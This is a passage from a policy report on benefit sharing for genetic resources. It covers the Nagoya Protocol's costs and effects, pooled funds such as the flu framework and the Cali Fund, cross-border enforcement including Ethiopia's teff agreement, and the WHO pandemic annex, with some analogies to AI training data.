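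The offices that review applications need people who understand genetics, biotechnology, biodiversity law and contract negotiation, and many countries don't have enough of them. Donors have paid for some of the training. Germany, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom funded the ABS Capacity Development Initiative, which ended in December 2025 after 20 years, and its *Final Report* (2026). The parties' own reports list about 342,000 people trained, three-quarters of them in India. Even at $50 a person, training them would have cost $17 million, about a third of all the money that countries received.

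Part of this spending sets up a system and should not recur every year. The CBD Secretariat suggests standard application forms, model contracts and online permits, which would lower costs for both sides. These would help firms much less if every country designed its own.

### Effects on research

Most of the permits countries have issued are for non-commercial research, so scientists with no product to sell must go through much of the same procedure as companies. Prathapan, Pethiyagoda and colleagues (2018) complained in *When the cure kills*, a short article in *Science* with 172 co-signatories from 35 countries, that this was damaging biologists' work. They argued that countries had written strict rules because they expected commercial income, and that the rules had held back local scientists and collaboration with foreign ones. Taxonomists, who identify and name species, were among those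 worst affected. Because a species has to be identified before anyone can protect it, the biologists thought the rules were weakening conservation, the Convention's first aim.

The article reflects the experience of many scientists in many countries, but its signatories had a stake in the matter because they had to fill in the forms. It did not measure how much research the rules had prevented. A reply in Mongabay-India (2018) argued that people had misconceptions about the benefit-sharing rules, but agreed that India should apply its law more simply.

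Laird, Wynberg and colleagues, who have studied benefit-sharing deals for many years, made a broader criticism in *Rethink the expansion of access and benefit sharing* (2020), also in *Science*. They argued that governments should reconsider a system built on individual transactions before extending it to digital data. This was also a policy argument, and it does not show how much research the rules have stopped.

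The best measurement concerns plant collecting. Researchers led by Samuel Brockington, curator of Cambridge University Botanic Garden, analysed records from fifty botanic gardens and arboreta, covering 1921 to 2021. According to *A rude awakening*, by the international botanic garden network BGCI, they concluded that the Convention had effectively halved the rate of plant collecting. Botany One reports that Brockington called this a "remarkable demonstration of the power and value of international agreements". But the Convention also seemed to be keeping gardens from working with threatened species they could help save.

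The halving is large, but it is difficult to attribute all of it to the Convention, because the study compared the years before and after it and other things changed over the same period. Cosmos' *Plant crisis as botanic gardens exhaust ability to save plants from extinction* reports that the gardens had also stopped growing because of limited resources. A full garden has less reason to collect. The study covers living plants in gardens, so it cannot show what happened to work on microbes or dried specimens. It also does not separate the effect of the Convention from anything that the Protocol added later.

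Evidence on other fields is thinner. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol in Livestock Sector* calls the experience so far "not encouraging", but predicts that most of the effect on livestock research is still to come. Kenya has given permits for several non-commercial projects on native animals, mostly to its own agencies and research institutes. The public certificate for one project, which covered blood and feathers from 600 vulturine guinea fowl, withholds the permit holder's name. Records like these make it hard to tell whether foreign scientists are still applying.

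Fear of biopiracy may also affect patents and research together. *Biological Diversity in the Patent System* describes an anti-commons like the one Lawson and colleagues fear for AI data, created by rival claims of governments and patent owners to genetic material whose value is mostly potential. This theory about motives may explain why countries guard plants that earn them almost nothing, but it does not estimate the Protocol's effect on patenting.

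### Benefits other than money

Supporters of the Protocol object to judging it by revenue alone. The Secretariat found that 59 of the 74 parties that require consent had received non-monetary benefits, more than twice as many as had received money. The most common non-monetary benefit was access to research results, followed by scientific collaboration and training. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis in laboratories at home and abroad, and foreign partners paid several doctoral students' costs, including tuition, research and laptops. Costa Rica has received 99 final research projects and 33 scientific publications since 2020.

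Some of the benefits reached villages. Ethiopia reported that an agreement on *Osyris*, a kind of sandalwood, created more than 130 permanent jobs. The project also paid for the electricity that gives one village pumped water around the clock. Once the tree had commercial value, people set up nurseries to restore it to the rangelands.

Nobody has put a reliable value on these non-monetary benefits. Foreign scientists trained students and shared results with local universities before the Protocol, so some of this would have happened without it. If each of the 59 parties had received training and equipment worth $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million a year, about as much as the monetary benefits. That would double the total benefits, which would still be small compared with the compliance costs that Covington describes.

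The other defence is about rights. A community with the right to refuse can stop a project it dislikes, even if its consent would not fetch a high price. It can also embarrass a company that never asked for consent. *The Two Worlds of Nagoya* (2016), by Natural Justice and Public Eye, describes their 2010 campaign against Nestlé over patent applications on uses of rooibos and honeybush, two South African plants drunk as tea. They argued that Nestlé had broken South African law and the Convention. The campaign eventually led to an agreement to share benefits with the Khoi and San peoples, although the Protocol was not yet in force when the campaign began.

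Öko-Institut's *Nagoya Protocol*, a German study of provider countries' experience, likewise found progress towards fairer negotiations but persistent gaps in putting the rules into practice. Öko-Institut has noted, however, that there is little empirical evidence on whether ABS works. Much of that evidence comes from case studies, and individual successes are easier to write up than permits that led to nothing.

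Indigenous peoples have gained less than governments. Only ten parties reported receiving money for traditional knowledge, and only 3 percent of the published certificates cover it. The IIFB, which represents Indigenous peoples in the Convention's talks, expressed concern in its *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) about the "moderate progress" on provisions that relate to them. It wanted countries to do more training and let communities participate fully in designing the procedures.

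The Protocol's effect on conservation is also uncertain. By the time governments negotiated it, fairness had overtaken conservation as the main aim of benefit sharing. Seventy-three parties reported that the Protocol had helped conservation, 39 of them only "to some extent". These governments were judging their own policies, and few of them track how they spend the money from benefit sharing.

### Late reports and young laws

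The totals certainly leave out some of the money. Reports were due on 28 February 2026, and many arrived late. The ABS Clearing-House's *National Report on the Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* page lists reports from 112 of the 142 parties, more than either published count includes. Many governments also have no system for recording benefits, and some keep the sums confidential.

Missing reports are unlikely to raise the total much. Van Vooren and Gevrenova's count left out about 39 parties. If each had received the average for reporting countries, about $524,000, the total would rise to about $74 million, or less than $9 million a year. Countries with large receipts also have the most reason to report them. Unrecorded and confidential payments could be larger, but they would have to be many times the reported total to approach the sums people once hoped for.

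Supporters can also say it is too early to judge. Thirty-seven countries have joined since February 2018, many parties are still writing their laws, and a plant collected in 2020 may not become a product until the 2030s. According to the official review that IIFB commented on, benefits are expected to become more widespread as countries put their rules into practice. Costa Rica gives this argument some support, since its income became more promising when it turned to cosmetics and supplements. But it has been making such contracts since 1991, longer than almost anyone, and it now receives $742,000 a year, about 15 cents per inhabitant.

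## Pooled benefit-sharing funds and who paid into them

A pooled fund avoids most of the transaction costs of the Nagoya Protocol's separate contracts, but it does not by itself give companies a reason to pay. Governments have agreed on four such arrangements since 2001, for seeds, flu viruses, genetic sequences and life in the high seas. The flu arrangement has raised about $28 million a year, while the one for genetic sequences had received $7,085 in total by October 2026.

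### One contract for seeds

Separate contracts with each country work badly for crops, because farmers have carried seeds between continents for thousands of years and breeders combine many older varieties in each new one. The pedigree of the wheat variety Veery, for example, includes 51 parent varieties from 26 countries. Under the Nagoya approach, its breeders might have needed 26 agreements.

In 2001 governments adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty). It set up a common system for 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize. Member countries make the seeds in their public gene banks available through it, and breeders can order samples for free or for a small fee. Under the treaty, this easy access counts as a benefit in itself, and gene banks have sent out several million samples.

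Anyone who orders seeds from the system accepts a legally binding standard contract, which the members agreed on in 2006. A breeder owes money only after selling a new variety that contains material from the system, and only if other breeders may not freely use that variety for research and breeding. The rate is 1.1 percent of sales less a 30 percent deduction, or 0.77 percent of sales.

If a company sells $5 million a year of a patented wheat that its rivals may not breed from, it owes $38,500 a year. If it instead protects the wheat with plant breeders' rights, which let rivals use the variety in their own breeding, it owes nothing, although the contract encourages a voluntary payment. Companies can also choose to pay 0.5 percent of their sales of all varieties of a crop, whatever the source of the seeds. A company with $100 million of wheat sales would then pay $500,000 a year, when the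 ordinary terms might cost it nothing, so companies have unsurprisingly shown little interest.

A new variety takes about ten years to breed, which delayed payments further. In 2018 the treaty's secretariat announced the first payment from a user, $119,083 from Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable-seed company, for ten varieties. Until then the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund had relied mainly on government donations. Members had hoped to raise $116 million by the end of 2014 but raised less than a quarter of that. Norway volunteered to contribute 0.1 percent of the value of the seed sold there each year, but the money comes from taxpayers, and no seed company is obliged to match it.

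In 2013 the members set up a working group to repair the system. Its main idea was a subscription. Seed companies would pay a small percentage of all their seed sales each year for access to the whole collection. Payment would then not depend on a patent or on proof that a variety descended from a particular sample. Richer countries also wanted to add more crops to the system, while many poorer ones wanted breeders to pay for using sequence data. Talks failed in 2019, and governments were still negotiating when the treaty's governing body met in Lima in November 2025.

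### Flu viruses for vaccines

Flu vaccines have to match the viruses that are spreading. Manufacturers get those viruses through a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. National laboratories send in samples, and the network chooses suitable strains and passes them on. Until 2011, manufacturers owed nothing in return to the countries that supplied the samples.

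By 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Early that year its government stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization's flu surveillance network, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. Indonesians could expect to get little of such a vaccine in a pandemic, because rich countries had reserved much of the world's production. The government argued that it had the same authority over viruses on its territory as over its plants. Health officials elsewhere replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, Indonesians included, because the network could no longer watch for dangerous changes in the virus.

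WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of talks. Under the framework, companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and use WHO's flu surveillance network together pay a yearly sum equal to half of the network's running costs. The network cost about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe about $28 million a year, which they divide mainly according to their flu sales. WHO has collected the money since 2012 and received more than $200 million in the first ten years. It spends most of this on helping countries detect and prepare for outbreaks, and keeps some in reserve for a pandemic.

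To secure vaccines, the framework also requires manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before they receive a flu virus with pandemic potential. Each manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list of six, which includes donating about 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine, reserving about 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Donations are due as the vaccine is produced. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, by contrast, donated vaccine reached many poorer countries only after the worst had passed.

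No flu pandemic has yet tested these contracts, and a government could still forbid its manufacturers to export vaccine. The framework covers only flu, so it did not help with COVID-19. The talks on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement are about a similar system for other pathogens.

Another weakness is that the contract applies only to physical viruses. In 2013 Chinese scientists posted the gene sequences of a new bird flu, H7N9, online. Within about a week, a team that included the drug company Novartis had used synthetic DNA to make a virus for a vaccine, without a sample from China. The team was trying to save time, but a company could use the same method to avoid the contract.

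### Working from a database instead of a sample

The Nagoya Protocol has the same gap. Suppose a university team collects a soil bacterium in Cameroon under a permit for non-commercial research. The team sequences the bacterium's DNA and publishes the sequence, as scientific journals usually require. A detergent company in Switzerland searches a public database and finds that the sequence includes a gene for an enzyme that works in cold water. It orders a synthetic copy of the gene, puts it into yeast and brews the enzyme. The company never needed a sample, so it never applied for a permit, and Cameroon has no contract with it to enforce.

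The American company Regeneron did something similar with its Ebola treatment. It worked from the published sequence of a virus from the outbreak that began in Guinea, and it owed Guinea nothing for using it. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have used open genetic databases for free, and that many have made large profits.

Makowska-Curran (2026) notes in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a London School of Economics working paper, that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their benefit-sharing laws to sequence data from their territory. These laws have little effect on the large public databases that combine data from all over the world, because a country can't keep people out of those databases the way it can keep collectors out of a forest.

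The Cali Fund is an attempt to leave the databases open and charge the companies that profit from the data. Making all users register and pay would also affect scientists in Cameroon and the laboratories that track new diseases, and the databases are useful largely because everyone can search all of the data at once.

### The Cali Fund's terms

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund at their conference in Colombia in November 2024, and it opened in February 2025. Any large company in a sector that benefits from genetic sequence data is supposed to contribute, whether or not anyone can link its products to a particular sequence. A company counts as large if its three-year averages exceed at least two of these thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

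The suggested contribution is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. Makowska-Curran assumes that each company would pay whichever is lower, so companies with profit margins above 10 percent would pay based on revenue and those with lower margins would pay based on profit. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $10 million. A seed company with $1 billion in revenue and $50 million in profit would pay $500,000, or nothing if it made a loss. Most drug companies have margins above 10 percent, so their contributions would be fairly steady, while those from most other sectors would rise and fall with profits.

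This rule would be generous to an AI company. Anthropic made an accounting loss in the first half of 2026, so it would owe nothing even if the whole company counted as a user of sequence data.

Payment is also voluntary. Many African and Latin American governments wanted a binding rule, and drafts of the agreement used "will" and "shall". Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the final text used "should" instead. The decision asks governments to encourage contributions through their own laws. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental talks, the mechanism contains "non-binding elements" and its rates are indicative.

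### Forecasts and payments

Expectations were high at first. IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, called the fund "a promising success" and the most significant achievement of the Cali conference. A 2024 analysis that the Convention had requested put the fund's possible income at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Makowska-Curran based her estimate on the accounts of 21,690 companies in 100 countries. If all of them paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. At the level of voluntary participation she considers realistic, it would receive $929 million. Drug companies would supply almost half of that, because she expects them to be more willing to pay than most other companies.

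If everyone paid, companies in information services and AI would owe about a quarter of the total, or roughly $900 million a year. If payment were voluntary, their share would fall to 11 percent, or about $100 million. These figures exclude the United States, and therefore most frontier developers.

The Cali Fund stayed empty for its first nine months. Its first contribution was $1,000 in November 2025 from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation. Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) notes that the company was too small to meet the fund's thresholds, so it was not expected to pay. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, described the payment as an "ice-breaker" for hesitant companies.

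By October 2026 the British company Prozomix had added $5,000 to the fund, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had added $1,085. According to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), these and one earlier payment made up the fund's entire $7,085, and two more companies had promised another $3,571. Separate contracts under the Nagoya Protocol bring in about $6.2 million a year.

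Makowska-Curran warned that her figures would overstate the early years. Participation in voluntary schemes usually starts low and grows as membership becomes a mark of good behaviour. Juliette Landry of IDDRI also thinks the amount so far is too small to show whether the fund has succeeded or failed. Still, the forecast of $929 million depends most on drug companies, and none of the largest had paid anything after twenty months.

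### Why companies have held back

The British government tried to find early contributors. Through a freedom of information request, Dwyer obtained emails in which officials asked AstraZeneca in December 2024 whether it would like to be an "early mover". AstraZeneca replied that it was still working out its position, and it declined an invitation to a meeting the next month. GSK, the other large British drug company, said it was waiting for clarification. Dwyer estimates that at the suggested rates AstraZeneca would owe $54 million to $88 million a year and GSK $41 million to $46 million.

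A company that pays would compete with others that don't. If a drug company gives up $50 million a year and its rival gives nothing, the rival has $50 million more for research or shareholders, and both can still use the databases. Landry expects companies to keep asking why they should pay first, unless countries offer strong and consistent incentives. Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said in October 2026 that no country had such a law or was discussing one.

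Companies also worry about paying twice. A company that contributes is supposed to get a certificate showing that it has shared its benefits for that year. But if Brazil or India did not accept the certificate, the company might still owe money under that country's law. Other companies want to know what the fund would spend their money on.

Trade associations object to the rates. Sherrington and Healy (2026) analysed documents from the Convention's consultation in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, an article for the news site DeSmog. The IFPMA, the international association of drug manufacturers, called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose their own contributions. It also wanted a guarantee that the fund would remain voluntary. The British biotechnology association thought the income targets "unrealistically high".

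Some of these complaints have merit. The suggested rates apply to a company's total revenue or profit, so a drug company that uses sequence data for one product in twenty would pay the same rate as a rival that uses it for all of them. In an email to the British government, GSK proposed that organisations using the databases pay a subscription based on their size. This would spread the cost over more users and would probably be cheaper for GSK.

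Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Carbon Brief that complaints about legal uncertainty would be more credible if trade associations encouraged large users to start contributing. She thinks the associations are driving the hesitation because they don't want to set a precedent. The IFPMA's request for a guarantee that the fund would stay voluntary fits her view, since better rules would not remove an objection to mandatory payment.

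### What the Yerevan conference decided

The parties had a chance to change the fund's rules at their next regular conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Shortly before it ended, the conference's president invited ministers to discuss the remaining disputes. The main questions, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources*, were whether companies could calculate their contributions only on products that use sequence data, and whether the fund should issue certificates and pay out money immediately or wait until the parties had refined the rules.

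The president then submitted a draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the countries approved all the major texts, though some details of the draft may have changed first.

The draft keeps the rates at 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. It postpones a decision on charging by product, and calls for a study and for comments on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means. If there is money for one, a new working group would make recommendations to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028.

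The draft gives companies some of what they wanted on certificates. The fund's steering committee could issue them every year on a trial basis, though only to companies that contribute money. But the draft leaves national benefit-sharing laws and existing contracts unchanged, and only invites countries to explain what they would have to do to recognise a certificate. A company could therefore pay the fund, receive its certificate and still face a claim from a country whose law covers sequence data.

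The fund could pay out before 2028 only if it first reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by October. If it did, half would go to countries, mainly developing ones, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Of the $75 million for countries, $15 million would be shared equally, $7.5 million would favour poorer countries and $52.5 million would be divided according to a biodiversity index. Of the other half, communities in developing countries would get $67.5 million and those in developed countries $7.5 million.

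The choice of a biodiversity index matters a great deal to poorer countries. The 2024 decision also allowed for payments according to where the sequenced material came from. Makowska-Curran found that if origin were the only criterion, a group of mostly rich Western countries would receive 47.8 percent of the money and African countries 6.4 percent, because rich countries have sequenced far more of their own species. Canada would gain more than any other country. With equal weight on biodiversity, origin and need, African countries would gain $140 million a year overall and Latin America and the Caribbean $90 million, under her voluntary forecast.

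An AI fund that paid countries according to how much training text they had supplied would have the same problem, because rich countries have also put more of their writing online.

The Convention secretariat's press release at the end of the conference, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (CBD, 2026), announced nearly $2 billion in new funding for biodiversity. The Cali Fund was not among the several examples it gave.

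### States that pay for the high seas

The High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026, puts the first obligation on governments instead of companies. It covers the ocean beyond any country's waters, where a microbe from a deep-sea vent has no provider country to sign a contract. Its members must share the benefits from organisms found there and from their sequence data.

Every developed country that joins must pay into a special fund each year an amount equal to half of what it already owes towards the treaty's running costs. If developed members owed $7 million of a $10 million annual budget, they would pay another $3.5 million into the fund. The duty is binding and easy to calculate, and a government can't escape it by saying that its companies have found nothing useful. But the sums are small, since the total can't exceed half of the treaty's budget.

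These payments continue until the members agree on a permanent system, which could include milestone payments, a percentage of sales, or a fee that rises with the amount of work a country does on marine genetic material. A member can delay the new system for itself by up to four years. The treaty has not been in force long enough to show whether members pay on time. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

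Governments do not always pay what they promise either. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature in developing countries by 2025. They had never agreed on a fixed share for each country, so no single government was clearly in default. The High Seas Treaty avoids this problem by fixing each country's share in advance.

### Why the flu money arrived

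| | Who owes | What triggers payment | Is it binding? | What came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant Treaty | Breeders who order seeds | Sales of a variety that others may not freely breed from | Yes, by contract | First user payment, of $119,083, in 2018; otherwise mostly government gifts |
| Flu framework | Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests | Use of WHO's laboratory network, every year | The vaccine contracts are; the framework itself is not a treaty | About $28 million a year |
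| Cali Fund | Large companies in sectors that use sequence data | Size and sector, every year | No | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| High Seas Treaty | Developed countries that have joined | Membership, every year | Yes, by treaty | Too early to tell |

The Plant Treaty's binding rule was not enough to secure prompt payment. Every breeder who ordered seeds accepted an enforceable contract, but the first payment took twelve years to arrive because the contract charges only for a kind of success that takes a long time and is easy to avoid. The Cali Fund avoids this problem by asking companies to pay every year, whatever they sell, but payment is voluntary. The flu framework also charges every year, and companies pay even though member states adopted it as a resolution rather than a treaty.

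Flu manufacturers have more to lose than the other payers because they need new information about viruses every year for their seasonal vaccines, and they get much of it from the network. Their business would suffer if the network stopped working or if countries stopped supplying it, as Indonesia did. Seed companies can fall back on their own collections, and a drug company that doesn't pay into the Cali Fund can still use every database. GSK's proposed subscription would give companies something to lose by not paying, but only if those that didn't pay lost their access.

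The number of payers may also matter. WHO divides a known total among a few dozen companies, so each can see roughly what its competitors owe, whereas the Cali Fund seeks contributions from more than 21,000 companies.

The sum is also modest, at about $28 million a year for the whole flu industry, roughly half of what AstraZeneca alone would owe the Cali Fund. The flu payment resembles a membership fee for a service that companies use, and we can't assume they would pay hundreds of millions as readily. But flu vaccines sell for several billion dollars a year, so the industry is paying well over 0.1 percent of its sales of those products. Companies do accept a rate of that size when it applies only to products that depend on what they receive.

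Four cases can't show which of these features matters most. The flu industry is also unusual, because governments are among its largest customers and can put pressure on a company that refuses to pay. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that a pool will attract contributions because its purpose is good and its rules are simple.

When nobody can deny users access, the alternative is to make them pay by law. A 2024 report by the consultancy ICF for the British government estimated that a compulsory levy of 1 percent on the profits of large British companies that depend on sequence data would raise £64 million ($85 million) a year, about 12,000 times what the Cali Fund has received worldwide. The levy would harm competition and innovation less than a flat fee or a subscription, though all three would do some harm. The British drug industry's association urged the government not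 to act alone, arguing that conflicting national rules would weaken the already weak incentive to contribute.

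## Enforcing payment across borders

A government usually has little power to make a foreign company pay. Suppose a European seed company owes a royalty to an African country where it has no office, warehouse or bank account. If the company doesn't pay, the country's courts have nothing to seize. The government has to prove what the company used and then sue it in Europe, and the company has to stay in business long enough to pay. Collecting from an AI developer could be just as hard.

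### Proof and courts

The best evidence of what a company used is usually in its own laboratory records, which the provider can't see. A physical sample leaves shipping papers and often a contract, but sequence data from a public database may leave neither. Bagley (2022), in *"Just" Sharing*, adds that researchers who use a sequence may not know which country it came from.

Users can also choose a source with fewer obligations. In 2017 a Canadian team that wanted the horsepox virus could have obtained it from an American government agency, under an agreement that affected the sale of later products. The team instead built the virus from a published sequence, apparently to avoid those terms.

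Published patent applications could reveal where a resource came from. In their chapter for Lawson, Rourke and Humphries's *Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources, Information and Traditional Knowledge* (2023), Frison and Tsioumani noted that no international rule required applicants to disclose this, though several countries had their own requirements. In May 2024 governments adopted a treaty requiring disclosure, which takes effect once fifteen countries have joined. Even then, a country generally could not revoke a patent for leaving out the origin unless the applicant meant to deceive.

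Proving where a genetic resource came from is not enough to secure payment if the company's home country has no duty to act. A German institute obtained the virus sequence behind Regeneron's Ebola treatment from a survivor of the Guinean outbreak. Anyone who wanted a physical sample from the institute had to agree to negotiate with Guinea over commercial products, but the institute published the sequence without that condition. Regeneron's home country, the United States, is not a party to the Convention or the Protocol, and Bagley explains that Guinea had no benefit-sharing law for Regeneron to break.

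The American government committed more than $400 million to the drug's development and bought all Regeneron could produce. It gave doses to the Democratic Republic of the Congo during later outbreaks, but Guinea, whose patient helped make the treatment possible, depends on American goodwill to get it.

An American company that signs a benefit-sharing contract is still bound by it, and a provider can sue in an American court. Members of the Nagoya Protocol must let providers bring contract disputes to their courts, but they don't have to pay the providers' lawyers. If a provider is owed €80,000, has a one in two chance of winning, and must spend €60,000 on the lawsuit whatever the result, it loses €20,000 on average by suing. A company that knows this can ignore the provider's requests for payment.

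### Ethiopia's teff agreement

The best-documented failure of a benefit-sharing contract concerns teff, a gluten-free grain that Ethiopians use to make the flatbread injera. *The Access and Benefit-Sharing Agreement on Teff Genetic Resources* (Andersen and Winge, 2012) reconstructs the case from documents and interviews with both sides.

In March 2003 Ethiopia's agricultural research organisation agreed with a Dutch company, Soil & Crop Improvement, to develop foreign markets for teff, and sent 1,440 kilograms of seed to the Netherlands. Four months later the company applied for a patent on processing teff flour. In April 2005 its successor, Health and Performance Food International (HPFI), signed a full benefit-sharing agreement with Ethiopia's Institute of Biodiversity Conservation.

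The agreement let HPFI use listed varieties of teff for ten years in products that were not traditional in Ethiopia, such as bread mixes and beer. Each year the company owed 5 percent of its net profit, with a minimum of €20,000, to a fund for Ethiopian farmers and teff businesses. It also owed 30 percent of its profit on seed sales and up to €10 for every hectare of teff that it or its seed customers grew in Europe. A breach carried a penalty of €50,000, and three arbitrators could settle disputes without appeal. In exchange, Ethiopia promised not to let anyone else use its teff for the listed products without HPFI's consent.

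On paper this was one of the strongest agreements of its time, but Ethiopia received €4,000 and a small research project that HPFI soon ended. The minimum payments alone would have come to about €80,000 over four years. HPFI sent one annual report, in Dutch. Its director, Hans Turkensteen, blamed poor communication and Ethiopia's 2006 ban on teff exports. He also said the company had helped farmers through a separate project with German aid money, but Andersen and Winge found serious irregularities in that project and little evidence that Ethiopians had benefited.

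HPFI had also overestimated the market. In 2007 it made a profit of €96,000 on a turnover of €828,000, so the minimum payment would have taken about a fifth of its profit. It lost €307,000 the next year.

Meanwhile, HPFI's directors had set up another teff business. In May 2008 HPFI sold them the patent for €60,000, and they probably took over the seed stocks as well. A Dutch court declared HPFI bankrupt in August 2009. The new business grew at least 1,000 hectares of teff in Spain the following year. That could have brought Ethiopia up to €10,000 in licence fees under the old agreement, but only HPFI had signed it.

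Nobody officially told the Ethiopian institute about the bankruptcy for more than a year. In November 2011 it claimed the unpaid benefits, the €50,000 penalty and the withdrawal of the patent, but the official handling the bankruptcy expected little money to be left. The institute had never used the arbitration clause. Lack of money, lack of legal knowledge and the language barrier made it hard to pursue HPFI in the Netherlands. The Dutch ambassador had signed the agreement only as a witness, so the Dutch government had no duty to step in. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, who had mediated the negotiations, concluded that without international law on compliance such a deal is "a matter of a gentleman's agreement".

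The patent also made it hard for Ethiopia to find another partner in the six countries where it was in force, including Germany and the Netherlands. It covered dough, many kinds of baked goods, and flour from teff that had ripened in storage for some months, which is common practice in Ethiopia. HPFI had argued that it needed the patent to earn profits it could share. The Ethiopian negotiators had not seen the patent's claims, and they thought a European patent on processing would not affect Ethiopia.

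Ethiopia's interests finally prevailed through a dispute between other parties. By 2015 the Dutch patent belonged to Ancientgrain, another company that Turkensteen represented. According to RVO's *Advies 1023977* (2015), an opinion from the Dutch patent office, Ancientgrain's opponents brought two plant breeders, Arnold Mulder and Lodewijk Turkensteen, to a hearing. HPFI had fired both in 2007 after they protested against the end of the research project with Ethiopia.

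Ancientgrain sued the baking company Bakels for infringement in 2014. In November 2018, a court in The Hague ruled that both Dutch teff patents were invalid because baking bread from the flour and mixing grains took only ordinary professional skill (Wolters Kluwer, *Teff patents declared invalid, ‘great news’ for Ethiopia*). The court also ordered Ancientgrain to pay Bakels more than €130,000 in costs (Dutch News, *Dutchman loses patent on Ethiopian flour*, 2019). If Ethiopia had brought a similar case and lost, costs of that size would have exceeded six years of HPFI's minimum payments.

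A better contract could have bound affiliated companies, as Andersen and Winge recommend, and tied the patent to the payments. It could also have required a deposit that Ethiopia could keep if HPFI broke the deal. But a small company that struggled to pay €20,000 a year might not have signed on those terms. Andersen and Winge also suggest an international ombudsman, or a body that can act for providers. Under the Plant Treaty, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization fills this role and can pursue a breeder who breaks the standard seed contract. Such a body would spare a poor country the cost of a lawsuit, but it could not collect from a company with no money.

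### Checks in the user's country

The European Union's Regulation 511/2014 puts part of the burden on users and their own governments. A European company or university that does research on a genetic resource must make sure it obtained the resource legally. It must get the provider's certificate, or equivalent information about consent and contract terms, pass this on with the material, and keep the records for twenty years after it stops using the resource.

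Users declare that they have done this, first when they receive outside research funding and again when they finish developing a product. National authorities inspect a selection of users and can follow up complaints from provider countries. Each member state sets its own penalties. Germany's fines go up to €50,000, while France can impose a year in prison and a fine of €150,000, or up to €1 million if the use was commercial.

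These checks cover how a company got a resource and do not collect what it later owes. HPFI had consent and a contract, so it could have made an honest declaration while paying Ethiopia nothing. The directors' new company would have found an honest declaration harder, because HPFI had no right to pass on the seed. But the regulation covers only research and development, so a company that just grew and milled teff would have had nothing to declare. It also excludes material obtained before October 2014, and the European Commission does not apply it to research using only published sequences.

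The Commission's first report on the regulation, in 2019, came too early to measure its effect because several member states had been slow to appoint authorities and set penalties. Provider countries reported only small payments in 2026, after more than a decade of European rules, which suggests that the regulation has not brought in much money. Better compliance may have prevented some illegal collecting, which would not appear in the payment figures.

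India uses patent applications to enforce benefit-sharing. Anyone who seeks a patent on an invention based on Indian biological material needs approval from the National Biodiversity Authority, which can demand a share of the benefits. Patent applicants in India must also state where their biological material came from, and a competitor can challenge the patent if this information is missing or wrong. A company that wants to sell a patented medicine to India's 1.4 billion people therefore has a reason to cooperate.

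India also publishes its permits on the ABS Clearing-House. In 2015 it issued the first international certificate, which let a researcher from the University of Kent study the medicinal knowledge of the Siddi community in Gujarat. India has since issued more certificates than any other country.

A company can escape much of this by not applying for an Indian patent, or by using the same species from Sri Lanka. Indian law also requires approval for patents sought abroad, but foreign patent offices don't have to enforce it. For traditional medicine, India has instead given several foreign offices access to a digital library of its old remedies, which examiners can search before granting a patent. The library earns India no royalties, but it can keep others from patenting what Indians already knew. A similar record of how Ethiopians store teff might have stopped the Dutch patent, since Andersen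 and Winge found that examiners rely heavily on information others bring them.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The World Health Organization's member states are trying to agree on enforcement before a treaty takes effect. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. After a round of talks in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

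The agreement already sets the main benefit. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it makes them. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and make the rest of the 20 percent available at affordable prices. The difficulty is that a manufacturer owes this only if it has signed a contract with WHO.

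Two models for the annex were under discussion in July 2026. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes a "Federated Model" from the African countries and a "Hybrid Model" from the European Union. Both would use a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, recognise existing sequence databases and rely on legally binding contracts. They differ over where to keep samples and data, on what conditions to share them, how to bring in old and new sequences, and when a company's obligations would begin.

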